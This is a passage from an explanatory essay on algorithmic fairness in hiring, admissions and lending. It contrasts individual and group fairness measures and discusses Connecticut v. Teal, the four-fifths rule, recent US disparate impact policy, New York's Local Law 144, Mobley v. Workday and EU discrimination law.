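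The metric could be unreliable between groups because the same record means different things for different people. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the qualities that a decision should depend on from the recorded attributes. A college might care about perseverance but have only questionnaire results. Since it can't observe perseverance directly, it has to assume how the two are related. Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions.

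- "What you see is what you get" means that the records preserve the real differences between applicants, apart from small errors.
- "We're all equal" means that the groups have almost the same distribution of the real qualities. A large gap in the records then comes from structural bias, which distorts the records of some groups more than others.

If the records are accurate, treating people with similar records similarly also treats people with similar qualities similarly. Errors from the records and the decision procedure add up. Suppose the distances between applicants' records differ from the distances between their real qualities by at most 0.01, and the decision procedure changes the distances between records by at most 0.02. Two applicants whose real qualities are 0.05 apart then get results at most 0.08 apart.

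If the groups are in fact equally qualified, a procedure that follows biased records passes the bias on, and equalising the groups' results corrects for it. But if their qualifications differ, equalising results discriminates against the better-qualified group, because its members get worse decisions than less qualified members of the other group.

Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups do differ but a college should treat them as if they didn't. For example, one group's lower achievement may be due to poor local schools, which its members did not choose. The mathematics is the same under both readings, but evidence can refute only the first, that the groups are in fact equal. The readings may also have different practical consequences, since a student with a misleadingly low test score may need no help at college, while one who went to a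 bad school may need a good deal.

Data on outcomes may not settle which assumption is right, because recorded outcomes can also be inaccurate. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of predicting reoffending when police are more likely to arrest one group for the same crime. Suppose 40% of each group reoffends, but the police catch 75% of reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other. The recorded rates are then 30% and 20%, and a model trained on them will rate the first group as riskier. Error-rate measures use the same records, so they cannot reveal the problem.

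The truth may also lie between the two assumptions. Friedler and colleagues note that biased records can exaggerate a real difference. Binns adds that a group with worse records could even be better qualified than the other group if its members had more obstacles to overcome.

### Adjusting the similarity metric

Binns shows how a college could build a belief about past injustice into a measure of individual fairness. Suppose its admissions panel decides that adversity lowers group A applicants' scores on the SAT, a US admissions test, by an average of 100 points. The panel can then count a group A applicant who scored 1500 as similar to a group B applicant who scored 1600.

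Suppose B applicants' scores are evenly spread between 1200 and 1600, and A applicants' scores between 1100 and 1500. The college adds some number of points to A applicants' scores and admits everyone whose adjusted score is at least 1400.

| Points added for group A | Actual score an A applicant needs | Share of A admitted | Share of B admitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1400 | 25% | 50% |
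| 50 | 1350 | 37.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 1300 | 50% | 50% |

Adding 100 points to each A applicant's score makes the selection rates equal. The college then admits an A applicant who scored 1350 and rejects a B applicant who scored 1350. Under a metric that uses actual scores, these two are identical, yet the college treats them differently. Under a metric that uses adjusted scores, the A applicant has 1450 and the B applicant has 1350, so they are not alike. Everyone with the same adjusted score gets the same decision, so under this metric the same admissions do not conflict with treating similar applicants alike.

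The rejected B applicant can still object, but he has to dispute the 100 points. If the panel believed adversity explained only 50 points of the gap, similar treatment would give A applicants a selection rate of 37.5%, and the college would again have to choose between equal selection rates and similar treatment.

Dwork and colleagues suggest finding a metric that stays as close as possible to the original while bringing the groups close together. They connect this to the idea that unequal access to resources can leave people's potential undeveloped. But a metric chosen because it produces equal rates can't be evidence that equal rates are fair, so the college needs an independent reason for the 100 points.

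### Whether the conflict is only apparent

Binns argues that individual and group fairness do not conflict in principle. Either kind of measure can reflect either belief about why groups differ.

| Why the groups differ | Individual measure | Group measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal choices | Metric using unadjusted records | Equal calibration |
| Unjust circumstances | Metric adjusted for group | Statistical parity |

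The employer faces a dilemma because it combines an unadjusted metric with statistical parity, and the two reflect different beliefs. An adjusted metric can conflict with equal calibration for the same reason, but in that case the individual measure, rather than the group measure, favours the disadvantaged group. Binns therefore argues that the real disagreement is about what causes inequality and who should be responsible for those causes.

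Binns argues that individual measures don't achieve what legal philosophers call individual justice, though some people might prefer them because they seem to treat people as individuals. Individual justice means judging each person on their own circumstances, not by generalising from others. A similarity metric still gives everyone with the same recorded attributes the same chance. The SAT adjustment also generalises, since it gives 100 points both to an A applicant with an expensive tutor and to one who had to work every evening. A human reviewer might consider facts that the records leave out. Binns suggests that perhaps nobody should use machine learning for decisions that require individual justice.

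Jacobs and Wallach, in *Measurement and Fairness*, call individual and group fairness conflicting understandings of fairness. A group measure does not account for harm to individuals, so it can't serve as a measure of individual fairness. They think the debate is about values, including how much individual experiences should matter, and that putting it in mathematical terms makes it less accessible to the people the decisions affect.

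The loan example supports part of their case. Purple and green applicants had the same savings, so nobody needed to adjust the metric. Yet the program satisfied statistical parity and violated similar treatment. This shows that two measures can reflect the same belief about the data and still give different results.

However, the bank in that example could easily have satisfied both measures. Binns's explanation seems better for the hard cases, in which the groups differ. Suppose everyone agrees that women have less experience because employers used to turn them away, and that experience makes people better at the job. They can still disagree about whether an employer should discount the difference. Those who think it should can adjust the metric or equalise selection rates, and those who think it shouldn't can use unadjusted records or calibration. This is a dispute about values, as Jacobs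 and Wallach say, but either side can use an individual measure or a group measure.

The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* describes such disputes using the economist John Roemer's question of when the competition for desirable positions starts. A rejected applicant may think she earned her advantage in a fair competition, while the college thinks she acquired it before any fair competition began. Judging people by their records is easier to defend for senior jobs than for college places, provided the job applicants have had a fair chance to build a career. The chapter also warns against correcting fully for past injustice. A bank that assessed applicants as if centuries of oppression had not happened might approve a large loan for someone who can't repay it.

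### Why group results matter

A rejected man can point to a particular woman who got an interview, but the harm that group measures are meant to detect may be hard to see in any one decision. "Relative notions of fairness" compares race and sex with left-handedness. If one employer rejected left-handed people, we might consider that merely arbitrary. If left-handed people also had trouble getting an education, credit and housing, handedness would determine their position in society. Race is especially serious because children usually belong to the same racial group as their parents and can inherit the effects of earlier exclusion.

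Even moderate disadvantages can accumulate. Suppose people must pass four stages to reach a senior job, and members of one group pass each stage 80% as often as everyone else. Each stage just meets the four-fifths threshold, but the group reaches the job only about 41% as often (0.8⁴). An employer at the last stage could treat equally qualified candidates alike and still add to the disadvantage if the earlier stages affected who became qualified.

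Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, offer another reason to compare groups. Theories of justice usually describe what each individual should receive, but real systems make mistakes. Suppose two groups have the same size and the same number of creditworthy people, and a bank wrongly refuses 20 creditworthy people in total. All 20 have the same complaint, however the mistakes are distributed. If 18 belong to one group, Hertweck and colleagues would see a further, structural injustice. They accept that an individual measure or a causal model could in principle detect it, but comparing groups makes the pattern easier to find.

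Group results can also show that a similarity metric is wrong. Jacobs and Wallach discuss programmes that offer extra care to patients with the greatest needs. Some US health systems chose patients for these programmes by predicting their future costs, although people with poor access to care can have low costs and serious needs. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one such system and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs did not have similar health. A metric based on predicted costs would have counted those patients as alike, so the system could have passed a test of similar treatment, but comparing the two groups' health exposed the mistake.

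An employer can also discriminate deliberately through a proxy, and a gap in selection rates may be the first sign of this. The gap alone doesn't prove it, since an accounting firm, for example, might need a qualification that is more common in one group. But it gives an auditor a reason to ask whether the qualification is relevant to the job and why fewer members of the other group have it.

### Closing a gap without using the protected attribute in decisions

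An employer that wants to narrow the gap between men's and women's selection rates could openly use a different cut-off for each group. Some methods try to avoid separate cut-offs by using the protected attribute to train a model but not to make decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, found that such methods can treat similar people differently based on irrelevant attributes.

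Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job candidates and a past employer who had hired on work experience alone. Men had about 11 years of experience on average and women about 5, and women tended to have longer hair. An ordinary model hired women at 26% of the men's rate. The researchers then applied a method that used sex in training to equalise the rates. The new model did not take a candidate's sex as an input, so it favoured people with long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience, whom the past employer would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men with less experience.

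| Model | Women's hiring rate as a share of men's | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 26% | 96% |
| Trained to equalise rates | 105% | 74% |

The second model would pass a swap test for sex, but two women with the same experience could get different decisions because of their hair.

Few employers would knowingly give a model data on hair length, so Lipton and colleagues also used real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers simulated past discrimination by changing 25% of the women's acceptances to rejections. They then trained models on the altered records and tested them on half of the applicants. The method for reducing the gap turned 43 acceptances into rejections. Five of these applicants were women whose other attributes the model associated more with men.

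If the other attributes predict everyone's sex perfectly, a powerful enough model can infer it and in effect apply separate cut-offs anyway. If they predict it only partly, the model helps people who resemble typical women, including some men, and can harm women who don't. The method also gives employers an incentive to collect attributes that predict sex, even if they are irrelevant to the job.

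Lipton and colleagues prove that separate cut-offs lose the least accuracy for a given reduction in the gap, because changing a borderline decision barely reduces accuracy. If an applicant has a 52% chance of being suitable, rejecting him instead of accepting him lowers the chance of a correct decision from 52% to 48%. Separate cut-offs change only the decisions nearest the original cut-off, accepting women who just missed it and rejecting men who just passed. They also keep the order of applicants within each sex, and an employer can set them so that no woman loses a place.

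In the admissions test, the ordinary model accepted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. The method that hid applicants' sex raised this to 77.6% at most. Separate cut-offs for men and women reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and about 100% after losing less than one further percentage point of accuracy. But with separate cut-offs, a man and a woman with the same predicted chance of success can get different decisions because of their sex, which the law may forbid.

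## Equal overall results as a defence in discrimination law

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Courts recognise two kinds of claim under it, disparate treatment and disparate impact, which roughly correspond to individual and group measures.

Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. A claimant often tries to prove it by finding a person of another race or sex who was in a similar position and was treated better. This compares individuals, much like a swap test, although a swap test doesn't measure intent.

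A rule has a disparate impact when it is the same for everyone but excludes more of one group. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971, FindLaw), Black workers at a generating plant challenged the company's requirement that workers have a high school diploma or pass intelligence tests. Neither requirement was meant to measure whether someone could learn a particular job. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the order of proof that courts have traditionally used.

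1. The claimant shows that a specific practice causes a significant statistical gap between groups.
2. The employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

The claim therefore starts with a group measure, but a gap between groups doesn't decide the case by itself. An employer can defend a gap that comes from hiring every strong applicant, as long as its definition of "strong" fits the job.

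### Connecticut v. Teal

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court considered an employer whose selection process had a racial gap at one stage but not overall. In December 1978, 329 employees of a Connecticut welfare agency took a written test for promotion to supervisor. Anyone who failed was no longer considered. Winnie Teal and three other Black employees failed, although they had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. They sued in April 1979, arguing that the test excluded a disproportionate number of Black candidates and was not related to the job.

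More than a year later, about a month before the trial, the state made its promotions. It chose among the people who had passed, considering past performance, supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority. The appeals court said the state had also applied an affirmative action programme, which the state disputed.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ white rate |
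| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Won promotion, as a share of those who passed | 11 (42.3%) | 35 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Won promotion, as a share of those who took the test | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence because Black candidates had the higher promotion rate. The trial court agreed, but the appeals court reversed, and the Supreme Court ruled for Teal, five to four.

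Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that Title VII forbids practices that deprive "any individual" of employment opportunities. The statute's main purpose was to protect the individual employee, not the minority group as a whole. The state could not justify excluding Teal by pointing to its favourable treatment of other Black employees.

The majority held that the pass rates were enough to make the state answer the claim, not that the test was unlawful. The state could still win by showing that the test measured skills a supervisor needs.

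Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, accepted that Title VII aims to protect individuals, but he distinguished this aim from the way a claimant proves disparate impact. Teal had no direct evidence that the state had discriminated against her. She inferred that one stage of the process had probably disadvantaged her because it rejected a disproportionate number of Black candidates. Powell thought that someone who relies on group figures from one stage can't stop the employer from answering with group figures for the whole process.

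He also warned that the ruling could hurt minority candidates. An employer could stop using the test as a separate hurdle and combine the scores with everything else in a single decision. Only the final figures would then count, and the employer would have no legal reason to promote Black candidates at a higher rate than others. With 46 promotions among these 307 candidates, equal rates would have meant about 7 promotions for Black candidates instead of 11.

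Powell was right that the figures could not identify which candidates the gap in pass rates had harmed. If Black candidates had passed at the white rate, about 38 of the 48 would have passed, 12 more than did, but the figures don't show which 12 of the 22 who failed would have been among them. His conclusion is harder to accept, because the later promotions are not evidence of whether the test was fair to the candidates who failed it. Teal had failed, so she could not benefit from the state's generosity to candidates who had passed.

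### How close Teal is to the loan example

In Teal, as in the loan example, a defender of the process answered people who had done badly by pointing to their group's total. The majority's reasoning also applies to the loan example, where a loan to another purple applicant doesn't make up for a purple top saver's own rejection.

The wrongs differ, however, because the loan program has a separate rule for each group, whereas Connecticut gave everyone the same test with the same pass mark, and 53 white candidates also failed. Changing a candidate's race but not their score would not have changed the outcome at that stage, so the causal discrimination score for race would have been zero.

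Teal also needed a group statistic to bring her claim. If Black and white candidates had passed at the same rate, she would have had no disparate impact claim, even if the test had nothing to do with the job. Four white employees joined the suit under a state law that required promotion tests to be job-related, and their claim didn't depend on group rates. The decision therefore establishes that an employer can't cancel a gap at one stage with an opposite gap at the next, but it doesn't establish a general right to similar treatment.

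This wouldn't help the purple top savers, because the loan program has only one stage and selection rates are equal at that stage. If an employer hired people in the same way, the rejected applicants would have to claim disparate treatment.

Justice John Paul Stevens raised almost exactly this case at oral argument, according to the US Supreme Court transcript *Connecticut et al. v. Winnie Teal et al* (1982). He imagined a test with a pass mark of 75 for Black candidates and 65 for white candidates, followed by promotions that produced fair totals. Connecticut's lawyer, Bernard McGovern, was arguing for the bottom-line defence, but he conceded that it would not apply here because such a test would be discriminatory on its face.

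Brennan noted that a balanced workforce can sometimes help an employer rebut a claim that it discriminated on purpose. An employer that secretly picked applicants from one group at random could therefore offer its equal selection rates as evidence of good faith, which makes a hidden rule harder to challenge.

### The four-fifths rule

No one disputed the disparity in Teal's test, partly because the ratio of the pass rates was 54.2 / 79.5 = 0.68, below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule in the federal hiring guidelines.

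The rule gives the opposite result for the final promotions, where white candidates had the lower rate and the ratio was 13.5 / 22.9 = 0.59. But this result depended on very few people, and if the state had promoted 8 Black and 38 white candidates, the ratio would have been 0.88. The ratios alone don't show that the gap in pass rates was about 3.8 standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce, while the gap in promotion rates was only about 1.7.

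The result also depends on whether one counts passes or failures. If 98% of one group and 90% of another pass a test, the ratio is 0.92 and the employer is well within the rule, although members of the second group fail five times as often. The rule also doesn't measure how an employer chooses within each group, so the loan program has a perfect ratio of 1.

Under the guidelines' own bottom-line policy, federal agencies usually take no action over one component of a selection process if the whole process has no adverse impact, although the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) lets them examine a single component in unusual circumstances. Connecticut relied on this policy. The majority answered that it governs only when agencies choose to act, and that the agencies themselves had said a rejected individual could still go to court. The Justice Department filed a brief supporting Connecticut,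 but the EEOC, which enforces Title VII, declined to join it.

An employer with a low ratio has limited ways to raise it. Connecticut had lowered its pass mark to 65 for everyone, apparently to reduce the test's impact on Black candidates. US law prohibits employers from adjusting individual test scores by race (Hacker, Wiedemann and Zehlike, 2020, *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness*), so an employer cannot add points to one group's scores. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court also held that New Haven broke the law when it discarded the results of a promotion test to avoid a disparate impact. An employer may do this only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable.

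### US federal policy since April 2025

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. Several agencies have since gone further.

- In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional.
- In July, the Education Department dropped the standard for schools and now looks only for intentional discrimination, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
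- In August, the Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases, arguing that they in effect make companies take decisions based on race, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports.
- By October, the EEOC's proposal to withdraw the hiring guidelines had reached the White House, as Law360 reported.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion is the most important of these for claims like Teal's. Knappenberger reports that the office would limit disparate impact to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It would presume that aptitude tests are job-related, and an employer would only have to show that a practice was rational, convenient or helpful. Teal would probably have lost under this standard, because the trial court found no evidence of a discriminatory motive and she would have had to show that the test had no plausible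 connection with a supervisor's work.

Under this policy, a gap between groups is at most a clue to intent, so the federal government now looks mainly for disparate treatment. But the opinion guides agencies and does not bind courts. Teal is still precedent, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and rejected applicants can bring their own lawsuits.

Opponents of disparate impact reasonably worry that employers will hire to meet quotas to protect themselves. Teal's lawyer raised the same worry about the bottom-line defence. He told the justices that accepting it would come close to approving a "subjective quota system", because an employer whose totals matched would never have to justify its tests. If balanced totals are no defence, an employer has less reason to use a quota and more reason to use a test it can justify.

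Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach on similar grounds in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that the legal test is whether a screening device measures what the job requires, and that this test suits software whose rejections even the employer can't explain.

Evidence about groups may also become scarcer. The EEOC is trying to end the annual reports on workforce demographics that tens of thousands of private employers have had to file for 60 years, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). These reports cover employees, so they never showed selection rates, which require data on all applicants.

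### Automated hiring in New York and California

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them within the past year. The law requires the auditor only to compare groups' selection rates, as in the four-fifths rule, and the employer must publish the resulting impact ratios. The law sets no minimum ratio.

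The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, so it would expose a classifier that rejected every Black woman while keeping the rates for each race and each sex equal. It also applies to tools that decide who moves on to the next stage, so an audit of Connecticut's written test would have reported a selection-rate ratio of 0.68 regardless of the results of later stages.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose a tool scored men on their experience and gave women random scores with the same distribution as the men's scores. Half of each group would be above the median, and the published ratio of these shares would be 1. The audit does not require the auditor to compare two applicants with the same experience.

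The main American lawsuit over such tools is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that its screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). In 2024, the court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims proceed. In 2025, it provisionally allowed him to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

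*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused in June 2026 to dismiss further claims against Workday. The claims involve disability discrimination and California employment law, according to *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026). The ruling means only that the alleged conduct would be unlawful if it occurred, and the court has not found that the software discriminates.

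Mobley's disparate impact claims require group rejection rates, because his own rejections can't show why he was rejected. If every application had an independent 2% chance of success, about 13% of people who sent 100 would fail every time. He needs to show that the software rejects a larger share of older applicants than younger ones, for example. The disability claim may be different, since federal disability law also covers tests that screen out an individual with a disability. That claim would depend on whether the test excluded him and whether it is necessary for the job.

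Teal could matter if the case reaches a decision on race. An employer that used the software might still have hired a balanced workforce, perhaps by recruiting in other ways. Under Teal, that would not be a defence to a claim by an applicant whom the software had screened out.

### The European Union

EU law contains both kinds of measure. Hacker and colleagues point out that the EU's highest court interprets equality before the law, a right in the EU Charter, much as computer scientists define individual fairness. EU law also distinguishes direct discrimination from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. Hacker and colleagues expect most discrimination by AI systems to be indirect, since developers rarely intend it.

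Indirect discrimination requires a statistical gap, so Hacker and colleagues conclude that it is very hard to establish once a system satisfies statistical parity (equal selection rates). Equal selection rates are therefore a strong defence against such claims, but not against claims of direct discrimination. If there is a gap, the decision maker can justify it by showing that the practice is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. This is easier if the groups really differ in something relevant to the decision, and much harder if the gap comes from biased training data.

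A rejected applicant usually can't get the figures needed to prove a gap, because discrimination law gives no general right to see the data on suspicion alone. Hacker and colleagues suggest using data protection law instead, which gives people access to their own data and lets regulators audit algorithms.

EU courts also limit how an employer may close a gap between groups. In *Marschall*, the EU's highest court ruled that an employer may not automatically prefer one group after ranking the candidates. The employer must consider each candidate's circumstances, including any that count against moving that person down the list.

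The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes software that employers use to recruit or select people as high-risk. Developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and employers must assign people to oversee the system. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. It doesn't set a required selection rate or impact ratio, or require anyone to compare similar applicants. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.
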